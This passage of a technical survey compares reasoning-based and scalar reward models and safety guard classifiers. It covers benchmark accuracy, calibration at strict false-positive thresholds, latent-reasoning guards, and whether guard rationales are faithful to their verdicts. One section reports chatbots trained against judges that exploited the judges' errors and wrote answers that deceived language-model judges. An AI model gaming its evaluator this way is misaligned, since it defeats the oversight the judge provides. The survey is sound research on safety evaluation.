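The hybrids were more accurate than the scalar models on RewardBench, by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion. They led in every category, and on safety the 8-billion-parameter hybrid beat the 70-billion-parameter scalar model. The training prompts covered general chat, instructions and reasoning, with no dedicated safety dataset, so the safety test was at least partly new to both kinds of judge. But only the hybrids had learned from the larger model's critiques, which may have contained facts that the scalar models lacked.

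*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) avoided that problem by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on its own reasoning. The model judged each pair of answers several times and then, like GuardReasoner, went through preference training to favor its correct judgments over its wrong ones. The baselines included a Bradley-Terry model and a generative judge trained to output only its choice.

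All these judges trained on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general dataset, and scored around 73% to 74% on new pairs from it. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 81.9% and the label-only generative judge 78.9%. The gap was larger on safety, where the reasoning judge scored 91.0% and the best judge without reasoning 81.8%.

However, the reasoning judge's scores come from a majority vote over 32 attempts. Voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench, more than the reasoning judge's overall lead of 3.0. With one attempt per pair, the reasoning judge would probably have done no better overall than the label-only judge. Mahan and colleagues don't report how much voting added on safety, but it would have to be more than nine points to explain the whole gap there.

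### Answer-only training of a larger judge

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, Qwen-2.5-32B. The judge first learned to imitate reasoning from commercial models that had been told which answer was better. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. Before comparing answers, the judge writes a list of criteria and weights if the question is about safety or general chat, and solves the problem itself if it involves mathematics or code.

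| Training data | What the judge learned to produce | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB, a third benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | Choice only | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% |
| Full dataset | Reasoning at first, then choice only | 91.2% | 76.7% | 65.4% |
| Full dataset | Reasoning and choice throughout | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |
| About 9,000 pairs | Choice only | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| About 9,000 pairs | Reasoning and choice | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% |

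Reasoning added only half a point on RewardBench but about seven on RMB. The judge in the second row was trained to imitate reasoning and then trained on choices alone. Its average was only 0.4 points above that of the judge that never saw any reasoning, which matters to developers who want to train on rationales and then run the judge without them. NVIDIA's dual-mode Llama guard kept its gains when it gave only a verdict, but it was trained on both formats together. In RM-R1, the later training on choices alone may have erased what the judge had learned from the reasoning.

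These results combine safety with other subjects. Chen and colleagues report safety scores for several versions of the reasoning judge, but only overall scores for its comparison with answer-only training.

### A scalar model that judges safety better

The most direct comparison on safety is less favourable to critiques. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, trained several judges from Qwen3-4B on the same 43,201 items, a tenth of them safety pairs from the WildGuard dataset. The generative judge wrote criteria, an evaluation of each answer and scores, and was trained by reinforcement learning to rank the answers correctly.

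They also built a hybrid, LatentRM, in which a scalar model reads the critique. The reward for writing a critique $z$ about input $x$ is the logarithm of the probability that the scalar model then gives to the correct ranking $y$:

$$R(z) = \log p(y \mid x, z)$$

A critique earns more if it helps the scalar model find the right order, whatever scores the critique itself contains.

The study measured Kendall's τ on familiar data and accuracy on RM-Bench. Kendall's τ is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a ranking unrelated to the correct one.

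| Judge | Safety, familiar source (τ) | Safety, RM-Bench | Maths, familiar source (τ) | Maths, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, before reinforcement learning | 0.496 | 90.9% | 0.398 | 85.0% |
| Scalar | 0.929 | 94.8% | 0.606 | 71.1% |
| Generative | 0.758 | 93.1% | 0.541 | 90.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.850 | 95.1% | 0.685 | 90.9% |

Each safety item has two answers, so a τ of 0.929 means the scalar model ranked about 96% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 88% for the generative judge. On RM-Bench's safety items, the scalar model led by only 1.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance in a set of this size.

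In mathematics, the scalar model did better than the generative judge on familiar problems but fell almost 20 points behind on RM-Bench, where even the generative judge without reinforcement learning beat it. This would be expected if the scalar model had learned surface features of correct solutions in its training data. On safety, by contrast, its advantage shrank on new data but didn't reverse. This may be because refusals look much the same in any dataset, while a wrong step in a proof can look just like a right one.

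This comparison is limited because it used one training run per method, and because the scalar model scored each answer separately while the generative judge received the answers together. RM-Bench's safety data also comes from a new source, but its harms may also appear in the WildGuard pairs.

Those WildGuard pairs may explain why the results differ from the earlier ones. Critiques and reasoning clearly helped on safety in the 2024 experiments, whose training data had no dedicated safety set. They helped Qwen3-4B little or not at all, and its training data included 4,320 labelled safety pairs. This would fit the idea that rationales help most with harms the labels don't cover. But the studies also used different base models and methods, and general datasets can contain some harmful requests. A proper test would train judges with and without rationales, and each kind with and without the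 safety pairs.

### Does practice on mathematics help with harm?

Developers can easily produce training data for mathematics and code because a program can check the answers. If reasoning learned from that data also improved judgments about harm, developers could train a safety judge without labeling many examples of harm.

Mahan and colleagues' second experiment gives the clearest evidence against this. They trained the same kinds of judge on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems. On new items from that dataset, the reasoning judge scored 90.2%, slightly below the judges without reasoning, which scored about 94%. On RewardBench's reasoning category, the reasoning judge scored 87.2%, while the best judge without reasoning fell to 70.8%. So the judge that wrote out its reasoning transferred much better from one set of checkable problems to another.

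On the rest of RewardBench, which covers chat and safety, the reasoning judge's score fell from 78.0% to 75.0% after training on checkable problems. The judges without reasoning lost more, so reasoning reduced the loss from this narrow training.

General-purpose models show a similar separation. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, list these accuracies on RewardBench:

| Judge | Mathematics and code | Safety |
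|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 88.1% |
| OpenAI o1-mini, a reasoning model | 94.2% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 97.4% | 86.4% |
| J1, 70 billion parameters | 94.9% | 91.9% |

The first three models had no special training as judges. The two reasoning models beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on mathematics and code but did worse on safety. This shows that a judge can be excellent at checking solutions and only moderately good at choosing the safer answer. It doesn't show that reasoning made the models worse at judging harm, because they differ from GPT-4o in many ways besides reasoning.

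J1 is the best of the four on safety. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for choosing the better answer, on 5,000 mathematics prompts and 17,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations. For the conversations, a language model produced the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the user's request. This training raised accuracy on RewardBench's safety items from 77.6% to 91.9% for the larger judge and from 64.4% to 85.6% for an 8-billion-parameter version.

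These gains are large, given that the training data had no dedicated safety set. They may come from the conversations or mathematics in that data, or from practice at comparing answers. Whitehouse and colleagues didn't report results for a judge trained on the same pairs with labels only. They also selected their models by overall accuracy on RewardBench, which probably makes their scores on that benchmark a little high.

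Mathematics also has reference solutions, which safety data usually lacks. Mahan and colleagues note that *Generative Verifiers*, a 2024 study that trained models to check mathematical reasoning, relied on full reference solutions during training. A critique of a mathematical solution can be compared with the correct working, but for the question about how long a person can go without sleep, a critique can be compared only with a label and people's reasons for choosing it.

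### Copied critiques and rewarded reasoning

Judges that only copied a teacher's critiques often did badly on new data. In one of Mahan and colleagues' experiments, a model wrote rationales after seeing which answer was better, and a judge was trained to imitate them. This judge matched the best reasoning judge on data from the training source, but on RewardBench it did worse than the same model before training. Mahan and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar items the judge writes rationales unlike those it trained on, and then can't use them well.

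A judge trained entirely on reasoning from GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 70.5% on RewardBench, compared with about 77% for one trained on its own reasoning. But a judge trained only to imitate its own successful reasoning was hardly better than the untrained model. The improvement came only when training also taught the judge to avoid its failed attempts.

Ankner and colleagues found a related problem in their hybrids. When they trained the scoring layer on the teacher's critiques instead of the hybrid's own, the smaller model's average accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 points, which was more than its lead over the scalar model. The larger hybrid lost 3.03 points, which would still have left it ahead. In use, the scoring layer reads the hybrid's own critiques, so training it on the teacher's better ones did not prepare it for the hybrid's mistakes.

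RM-R1 combines imitation with rewards, and Chen and colleagues added the parts of its training one at a time.

| Version of the 32-billion-parameter judge | Safety | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.8% | 86.3% |
| Rewards for correct choices | 89.7% | 94.4% |
| The same, with instructions to write criteria first | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| The same, also sorting questions into chat and reasoning | 91.6% | 96.3% |
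| The same, after first imitating stronger models | 91.9% | 95.2% |

Rewards and better instructions produced nearly all of the gain on safety, and imitation added 0.3 points. All these versions write out their reasoning, so we can't tell from the table whether a judge that outputs only a label would have reached the same score. Much the same question remains open for RSafe, the guard trained on rewards for correct verdicts.

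Training a judge with rewards works only if the model already produces some useful reasoning to reinforce. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a dataset of human preferences, reports trying and failing to train a generative judge from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter chatbot model, then switching to a related model that already reasoned before answering.

### One critique or a vote

A generative judge can also assess the same answers several times and combine the results. This has helped less on safety than on problems with checkable answers. Ankner and colleagues averaged scores over as many as 16 critiques and found a benefit only in RewardBench's reasoning category, where it was at most 0.70 points.

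DeepSeek's generative judge, DeepSeek-GRM, gained more from combining several judgments, but again unevenly. According to figures that Whitehouse and colleagues collected, combining 32 judgments with the help of a second model raised its accuracy from 83.8% to 91.0% on mathematics and code, and from 88.0% to 89.5% on safety.

A likely explanation is that errors in arithmetic vary from one attempt to the next, so a vote can remove them. If a judge misunderstands what makes a request dangerous, it will probably make the same mistake in most attempts. Voting also takes more compute, since the judge generates about 32 times as much text for 32 critiques as for one.

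### Scalar models remain competitive

DeepSeek also trained a scalar model with 27 billion parameters, the same size as the generative judge. The scalar model scored 67.5% on PPE, a large benchmark of human preferences and checkable tasks. The generative judge scored 62.2% with one judgment and 65.2% with 32. Both models trained on 237,000 preference pairs, and the generative judge also trained on more than a million other examples. PPE has no separate safety score, so this result concerns judging in general.

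Results from published models trained on different data are also mixed. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter scalar model, had the highest RewardBench score, 95.1%, but scored only 70.9% on RM-Bench, where the best version of RM-R1 scored 83.9%. JudgeLRM, a small reasoning judge trained with reinforcement learning, averaged 64.3% over three benchmarks, below every scalar model in the comparison. *Think Twice* (2025), which introduces another reasoning judge, takes JudgeLRM's result as a sign that reasoning doesn't help enough in small models. But LatentRM averaged 82.8% on RM-Bench with only 4 billion parameters, so size doesn't fully explain JudgeLRM's result.

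High scores on the older safety tests may also overstate how reliable either kind of judge is. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses newly collected human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original benchmark. Most of its items have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50% (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). *Reward Auditor* (2025) altered the inputs in the safety parts of RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench and found that nearly all the judges it tested were fragile. They included internlm2-20b-reward, a scalar model, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general chatbot model.

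### When a chatbot trains against the judge

A judge that does well on a fixed test may still do badly when another model learns from its scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges in both situations. A large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, graded answers from 0 to 9, and its grades served as the correct labels. Smaller Qwen3 models learned either to predict the grade directly or to reproduce the large model's reasoning and then the grade. The reasoning judges were also trained with reinforcement learning, which mostly corrected badly formatted output.

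Before this training, most of the Qwen3 models agreed better with gpt-oss-120b when they reasoned first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found a similar benefit in judges without special training, which became less consistent when told to give a verdict without an explanation. After training, the gap on held-out answers was much smaller. A developer who looked only at this test might have chosen the judge that skips the reasoning, because it uses less compute.

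The researchers then used the judges to train chatbots. When the judge gave only a grade, the chatbots' scores from it kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall, because the chatbots had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. A chatbot trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge got high scores from gpt-oss-120b, while one trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning did not. Chatbots trained with judges without reasoning still scored lower when those judges were given a list of criteria written by gpt-oss-120b.

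Here, unlike in Mahan and colleagues' experiments, copying a teacher was essential. Judges that learned to reason from rewards alone did not produce the same results. The kind of rationale may explain the difference. Mahan and colleagues' explaining model already had the correct choice when it wrote, whereas gpt-oss-120b wrote its reasoning before it reached a grade, so the small judges were copying the steps that had produced the labels.

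However, the chatbots trained with reasoning judges got their high scores by writing answers that deceived language-model judges, including gpt-oss-120b. During training, a chatbot keeps producing answers unlike those the judge learned from, much as people trying to get past a guard model keep changing their requests. The reasoning judges handled these unfamiliar answers better, but the experiment measured general answer quality and did not test new categories of harm.

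## Running the judge with or without its rationale

A judge trained on rationales doesn't have to write them when it judges new content. NVIDIA's dual-mode Llama judge, for instance, kept most of its gains on new sources when it gave only a verdict. Leaving out the rationale saves time and can also help the judge catch more harm when the operator can accept only a few false alarms.

### The same judge in two modes

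Chegini and colleagues, mostly at Apple, trained Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's examples, including the rationales, and ran the resulting judge in two modes. In one, it wrote a rationale and then its classification. In the other, the researchers filled in the answer up to the classification, so the judge classified without writing a rationale. In both modes, the score was the probability of "Unsafe" as opposed to "Safe". These are the averages over nine test sets, weighted by the size of each set.

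| Measure | Rationale first | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 0.1% | 3.7% | 19.8% |

Writing the rationale raised the judge's accuracy but lowered every other measure. On OpenAI Moderation, accuracy was 81.4% with rationales and 66.6% in the verdict-only mode, while AUC was 0.921 and 0.950 respectively. The higher AUC means that the verdict-only mode ranked items better, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for its scores. An operator could probably recover much of the lost accuracy by moving the threshold.

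Rationales didn't help more on unfamiliar sources. Four of the test sets (OpenAI Moderation, HarmBench, SafeRLHF and XSTest) come from outside the judge's training data. At a 1% false positive rate, the judge's mean recall on these four was 39% without rationales and 5% with them. On the other five, it was 46% without and 18% with. The judge was also more accurate without rationales at the default threshold on HarmBench, SafeRLHF and XSTest. Some of these numbers are noisy. For example, XSTest has only 446 replies, so its threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on at most four false alarms.

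The experiment compares ways of running a judge. It had no judge trained on labels alone, so it gives only a hint about the effect of training on rationales. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B had a recall of 29.5% with rationales and 31.8% without them, at a 1% false positive rate. Training on GuardReasoner's data lowered recall by 15.7 points with rationales and raised it by 8.2 points without them. By this measure, training on rationales improved the judge only when it didn't write them. Training on the same labels without rationales might have produced the same improvement.

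Chegini and colleagues also tested eight models that hadn't been trained as judges, and all eight caught more harm at a 1% false positive rate without reasoning, so the loss of recall isn't specific to this training data. The differences ranged from about 2 to 24 points and were large for all three models built to reason before answering. Writing the labels "Safe" and "Unsafe" in capitals or lower case made little difference.

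### A million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and its judge performs as it did in these tests.

| Mode and threshold | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | False alarms per harmful request caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale first, 1% false positive rate | 138 | 9,990 | 72 |
| Verdict only, 1% | 400 | 9,990 | 25 |
| Rationale first, 5% | 460 | 49,950 | 109 |
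| Verdict only, 5% | 626 | 49,950 | 80 |
| Rationale first, default threshold | 769 | 152,847 | 199 |

At a 1% false positive rate, both modes produce about 10,000 false alarms, but the verdict-only mode catches nearly three times as many harmful requests. The reasoning mode has much higher recall at its default threshold, but its false positive rate there is 15.3%. The service would flag about 153,000 harmless requests while catching 769 harmful ones. If it blocked flagged requests automatically, it would reject more than one in seven harmless requests.

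The numbers would be different on real traffic. Test sets contain many borderline messages, so a service with mostly ordinary conversations might see fewer false alarms at the same threshold. But its recall might also be lower, because the recall figures assume the best threshold for each test set, and a live service usually has one threshold for everything.

### How a rationale makes errors confident

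To see where the false alarms came from, Chegini and colleagues interrupted rationales after every token and measured the probability of an "Unsafe" verdict. In one case, the rationale led the model to flag a harmless request for a script for a 60-second YouTube video about making money with AI tools. The probability started at 9% and fell to zero as the model restated the request. It rose again when the rationale turned to missing context and possible harm, and had reached 99% when the text mentioned people who might be vulnerable to scams and get-rich-quick schemes.

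The same rise appeared when the researchers averaged the probabilities over many false alarms. Some of the rise was inevitable because they had selected items that ended with the wrong verdict. Rationales also corrected many errors. One Llama-3-8B judge flagged 1,095 harmless items in verdict-only mode. Reasoning cleared 705 of them and added 63 new false alarms. Reasoning can therefore reduce a judge's false alarms while producing near-certain verdicts on those that remain.

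This certainty is a problem because a threshold can separate only items with different scores. Suppose that 3% of harmless messages and 80% of harmful ones all score exactly 0.999, and everything else scores near zero. A threshold just below 0.999 gives a false positive rate of 3%, and one above 0.999 flags nothing, so no threshold gives useful recall at a 1% false positive rate.

Part of the cause may be that the score depends on a single rationale. If $r$ is a rationale that the judge might write about message $x$, its overall probability of an unsafe verdict is an average over all such rationales:

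$$p(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r)$$

For a borderline message, the judge might write a rationale calling the message harmful 60% of the time and then score it 0.99. The other 40% of the time, it might write a rationale calling the message harmless and score it 0.01. The average score across many rationales is about 0.60, which correctly marks the case as doubtful, but a judge that writes only one rationale reports either 0.99 or 0.01.

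Other researchers have found similarly extreme scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a study of guards for images and text, reports that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. At a 1% false positive rate, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. At the same rate, Na measured a recall of 10.1% for a reasoning guard and 44.8% for LeanGuard, a label-only judge. LeanGuard also has a different architecture and newer pretraining, so rationales may not explain the whole gap.

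Rescaling the scores afterwards can't recover an ordering that they no longer contain, as *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) points out in its study of answers to scientific questions. The study also found less extreme scores in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 than in some other reasoning models, and suggests that their training is the reason. But a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 lost 18 points of recall in Chegini and colleagues' safety tests.

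Leaving out rationales doesn't guarantee reliable confidence scores either. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard both give direct verdicts, but *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found their confidence less reliable than that of its own guard model. Qwen3Guard in particular made more errors with confidence above 90%.

### Averaging the two modes

The most successful remedy Chegini and colleagues tried was to run the model in both modes and average the two scores. If the reasoning mode gives hundreds of items a score near 1, the verdict-only score determines their order. They tested this mainly on hallucination detection, where a model decides whether the supplied documents support an answer. These are the results for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model.

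| | Verdict only | Rationale first | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.4% | 85.8% | 86.0% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 51.8% | 39.2% | 58.0% |

Averaging helped less on safety. In the appendix's results for five models not trained as judges, the averaged scores did between 3.1 points worse and 1.3 points better than the verdict-only scores at a 1% false positive rate. Accuracy was usually close to or slightly above that of the better mode. Averaging also takes at least as much compute as writing a rationale for every message, so it is hard to justify for a safety judge that already works at a strict threshold.

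Changing the instructions also helped somewhat. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat in the reasoning mode from 21.5% to 40.1%, at a 1% false positive rate. The verdict-only mode still did better overall. Asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 worked badly, with average recall of 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without, probably because many items received the same round number.

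### CoLaGuard: replacing written steps with hidden ones

A developer may still want whatever a judge learns from rationales without the cost of writing them. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* describes CoLaGuard, which learns from GuardReasoner's data in stages:

1. The model learns to write full rationales, followed by the labels.
2. The researchers delete the first step of every rationale and put a hidden step in its place. The model has to produce the remaining steps and the labels.
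3. They delete the second step, then the third, and so on until there are six hidden steps.
4. In a final stage, they delete any written steps that are left, so the labels follow the hidden steps directly.

Normally, a language model turns its internal state into a word, and that word becomes the next input. In a hidden step, the internal state itself goes back in as input. This can confuse a model that has only ever received words, so CoLaGuard mixes the state with a blend of the words it was most likely to write next:

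$$\text{input}_t = \alpha\, h_{t-1} + (1-\alpha) \sum_v p(v \mid h_{t-1})\, e(v)$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the previous internal state, $e(v)$ is the numerical representation of word $v$, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.6 during training. A small extra network then adapts the result for use as input. Without the mixing, average F1 was 81.8 instead of 83.8. Training shapes the hidden steps only through their effect on the text and labels that follow, because the data doesn't specify what a hidden step should contain.

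CoLaGuard and GuardReasoner both had an average F1 of 83.8 across all the tests. The next table covers only tests from outside GuardReasoner's training sources and adds WildGuard, the label-only judge. All three judges have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Test set | WildGuard | GuardReasoner | CoLaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 72.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| HarmBench requests | 98.9 | 91.9 | 93.5 |
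| HarmBench replies | 86.3 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| SafeRLHF | 64.2 | 70.0 | 70.5 |
| XSTest replies | 94.7 | 94.3 | 92.0 |
| **Average** | 83.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 |

CoLaGuard performed as well as GuardReasoner on new sources, but so did WildGuard, which was not trained on rationales. The 8.2-point lead emphasised in the paper is over Llama Guard 3, a much weaker baseline on these tests.

The researchers also ran the finished CoLaGuard with fewer hidden steps. Its average F1 was 80.9 with none and 83.8 with all six, so the judge used them. They argue that training on rationales helped even without the hidden steps, because 80.9 is well above Llama Guard 3's 75.6. But Llama Guard 3 also learned from different examples. To isolate the effect of the rationales, the researchers would need a judge trained on the same examples with labels only, and preferably another trained with six hidden steps but no rationales.

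### LR-Guard: all the hidden steps at once

CoLaGuard computes its hidden steps one after another, whereas LR-Guard, from Islam and colleagues, appends 32 special tokens to each request and processes them all in a single pass. Eight tokens represent the argument that the request is safe, eight the argument that it is unsafe, and sixteen the deliberation between them. The rationales written by ARBITER, LR-Guard's teacher, have the same three parts.

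Training pulls a summary of LR-Guard's internal states in each part ($z_i$) towards a summary of ARBITER's states as it processes the corresponding text ($h_i$):

$$L_{\text{align}} = \sum_{i} \left[1 - \cos(h_i, z_i)\right]$$

LR-Guard also learns from the correct labels and from the probabilities ARBITER assigns to each label. When ARBITER's verdict is wrong, training leaves out its label probabilities and deliberation, and gives its two opposing cases a quarter of their usual weight.

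The table gives F1 on datasets that the judges didn't train on. LEG, the small classifier that marks unsafe phrases, is a baseline without rationales.

| Trained on → tested on | LEG | ARBITER | LR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 → WildGuardMix | 79.0 | 84.2 | 82.9 |
| Aegis 2.0 → ToxicChat | 70.0 | 71.8 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix → Aegis 2.0 | 81.6 | 81.9 | 82.3 |
| WildGuardMix → ToxicChat | 61.7 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
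| ToxicChat → Aegis 2.0 | 78.0 | 78.9 | 79.4 |
| ToxicChat → WildGuardMix | 67.5 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| **Average** | 73.0 | 76.4 | 76.3 |

LR-Guard matched its teacher on average and beat it in four of the six tests. Its lead over LEG is larger, but LEG is a much smaller model. Label-only judges closer to LR-Guard's size came within a point of it. AegisGuard, trained on Aegis 2.0, scored 82.1 on WildGuardMix, and WildGuard scored 81.9 on Aegis 2.0. The version of ARBITER without reasoning averaged 75.3 over the same six tests. None of these models is an exact control, because LR-Guard also uses a different loss and learns from a teacher's probabilities.

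Islam and colleagues tested whether the 32 tokens affected the verdict by replacing the tokens' internal states with those from another request. States from a request with the opposite label generally made the correct verdict less probable, while states from one with the same label made it more probable on average. The tokens therefore influence the verdict, but they might carry little more than a leaning towards "safe" or "unsafe".

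An operator can ask LR-Guard for a written rationale after the verdict. A separate set of trained weights then turns the hidden states into text resembling ARBITER's. This text does not affect the verdict.

### DT-Guard: rationales for the difficult cases

The judge in *DT-Guard*, from Ant Group, is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that outputs the user's intent, a harm category and a safety label, without hidden steps. Some of its training examples also include a rationale.

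Of the three judges, DT-Guard has the best test of rationale training, because the researchers compared versions that all output only labels when judging. Average F1 fell when every training example had a rationale, and barely rose when the researchers concentrated rationales on borderline cases. More than half of the drop on requests came from HarmBench, where F1 fell from 0.995 to 0.805, but F1 rose from 0.768 to 0.813 on OpenAI Moderation. A general shift in the judge's scores could explain both changes, as it seems to have done for Chegini and colleagues' judge, and a new threshold might then recover some of the lost F1. The researchers reported only F1 for this comparison, which isn't enough to tell whether the scores shifted.

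DT-Guard reached its final score of 0.878 after two more stages of training. The judge first assessed each training item three times. It then had extra training with rationales on the items it got wrong every time, followed by preference training on the items it got right only once or twice. The preference training gave most of the improvement. The label-only version had neither stage, so the final score doesn't show that rationales caused the gain. The training data also came from a large pool of existing safety datasets, so it's hard to say which test sets were new to the judge.

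### Tokens and time

GuardReasoner's 8-billion-parameter version writes about 260 tokens per item, while a label-only judge of the same size writes 17. The difference in time depends on how the service runs the judge. On one GPU, with software designed for high volume, GuardReasoner took 36 milliseconds per item and the label-only judge took 14.

*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* gives much longer times: 4,408 milliseconds for GuardReasoner, 342 for CoLaGuard and 111 for Llama Guard 3. The earlier GuardReasoner figure is probably so much lower because it divides the total time among many items processed together, while this one is closer to the wait for a single item. Islam and colleagues measured both single and batched requests. ARBITER took 9.8 seconds for a single request and 0.66 seconds per request in batches of 50. LR-Guard took 0.51 seconds for a single request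 and 0.06 seconds per request in batches.

The wait matters most when the judge has to finish before a chatbot can answer. Na makes the same point about robots, which may need a verdict within a single step of their control loop.

### Choosing a mode

An operator can test both modes on the same judge before choosing, with a separate threshold for each.

| Situation | Mode to try first |
|---|---|
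| The judge screens all traffic and can raise few false alarms | Verdict only |
| The operator sees only verdicts, not scores, and can't adjust the threshold | Rationale first, if its false positive rate is acceptable |
| A new policy permits things that the training labels treat as harmful | Rationale first, since this helped NVIDIA's judge |
| The judge has to answer quickly, and verdict-only accuracy is too low | Hidden steps |
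| Reviewers need reasons for flagged messages | Verdict only for everything, then rationales for flagged messages |

The last arrangement takes little extra computation. In the example with a million requests, the verdict-only mode flags about 10,400 at a 1% false positive rate. Writing 260 tokens for each of these adds 2.7 million tokens to the 17 million already needed for the verdicts. Reasoning cleared many false alarms for Chegini and colleagues' Llama judge, so the operator could also let the second pass cancel flags. But the second pass could also let harmful requests through, so the operator should first test it on flagged requests that people have already labelled.

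## Checking whether the rationale explains the verdict

A service's written rationale for flagging a message may not be the actual reason for the flag, though reviewers will tend to read it that way. The rationale can sound right but be incorrect, and even a correct one may not have affected the verdict. A rationale is correct if its claims about the message are true and support the verdict under the policy, and faithful if it describes what the verdict depended on.

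| Judge and rationale | Sounds right | Correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's judge approves a refusal because it "provides an ethical alternative", but the refusal provides none | Yes | No | Unknown |
| An invented judge flags a request for help in stabbing a flatmate and names the intent to injure, but it reacted only to the word "knife" | Yes | Yes | No |
| An invented judge flags "How can I not bomb the test at school?" because of the word "bomb" | No | No | Yes |

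*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines faithfulness as whether an explanation accurately reflects the process behind a prediction. A reader can compare a rationale with the message and the policy to check whether it is correct, but not whether it is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe faithfulness directly and that existing tests measure different things. Most tests change the message, the rationale or the context, then check how this affects the verdict.

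### Rationales that contradict the verdict

Reading a rationale can at least show whether it supports the verdict that follows. *ConsisGuard* describes two kinds of mismatch, under-enforcement, in which the rationale identifies a harm but the verdict is "safe", and over-enforcement, in which the rationale identifies no harm but the verdict is "unsafe". Both occurred in a judge trained on rationales in the ordinary way.

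Human annotators judged that ARBITER's deliberation contradicted about 15% of its labels and supported the correct label in about 80% of requests. ARBITER's error rates on the same dataset imply that its final label was correct for about 86% of such a sample. So when the deliberation and the label disagreed, the label was probably right about twice as often.

Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy. An automated evaluator scored ConsisGuard's rationales for consistency, based on whether they applied the policy and supported the verdict. One 3-billion-parameter version scored 8.53 for consistency and had an average F1 of 74.1 on requests, while another scored 8.20 but had an F1 of 80.6. Consistency also does not establish faithfulness, since a judge that always wrote a matching argument after reaching its verdict would get a perfect score.

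### Deleting the evidence

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* tests whether ARBITER's verdicts depend on the unsafe phrases it lists. The researchers took unsafe requests that ARBITER had correctly flagged, deleted the phrases it cited, and ran the judge again. If $p_i$ is the probability of "unsafe" for request $i$ before the deletion and $p_i'$ is the probability afterwards, the average drop is

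$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - p_i')$$

The average probability before deletion was 0.99 in every test. The table shows what remained after the researchers deleted all the cited phrases.

| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| ToxicChat | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

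The probability fell substantially in all nine tests, and fell further with each additional phrase deleted. This is fairly good evidence that the verdicts depended on the cited words. But the experiment had no control for deleting the same number of other words, and removing any part of a short request may make it less clearly harmful. The probability stayed relatively high on WildGuardMix, perhaps because the evidence of harm in its disguised requests is spread over more words than ARBITER cites.

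The result applies only to the phrases in correct "unsafe" verdicts, not to ARBITER's arguments or deliberation. It also doesn't show that the judge uses good reasons. A judge that flagged the question about the school test and cited "bomb" would pass this check, because deleting that word would change its verdict.

Editing a single fact is a more demanding test, because the judge has to respond to what the fact means. *JPO* (2026) describes such a test for models that predict criminal judgments. Legal collaborators changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of a drug, in each of 500 cases, and the researchers checked whether the predicted law, charge or sentence changed in the expected direction.

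The researchers also compared two prompts for a teacher model that had seen the correct judgment. One let the teacher start from the answer, and the other made it reason forward from the facts. The model trained on answer-first rationales predicted sentences less accurately and responded correctly to the edited facts much less often. This suggests arguing backwards from a label can weaken the link between the decisive facts and the verdict, at least in law.

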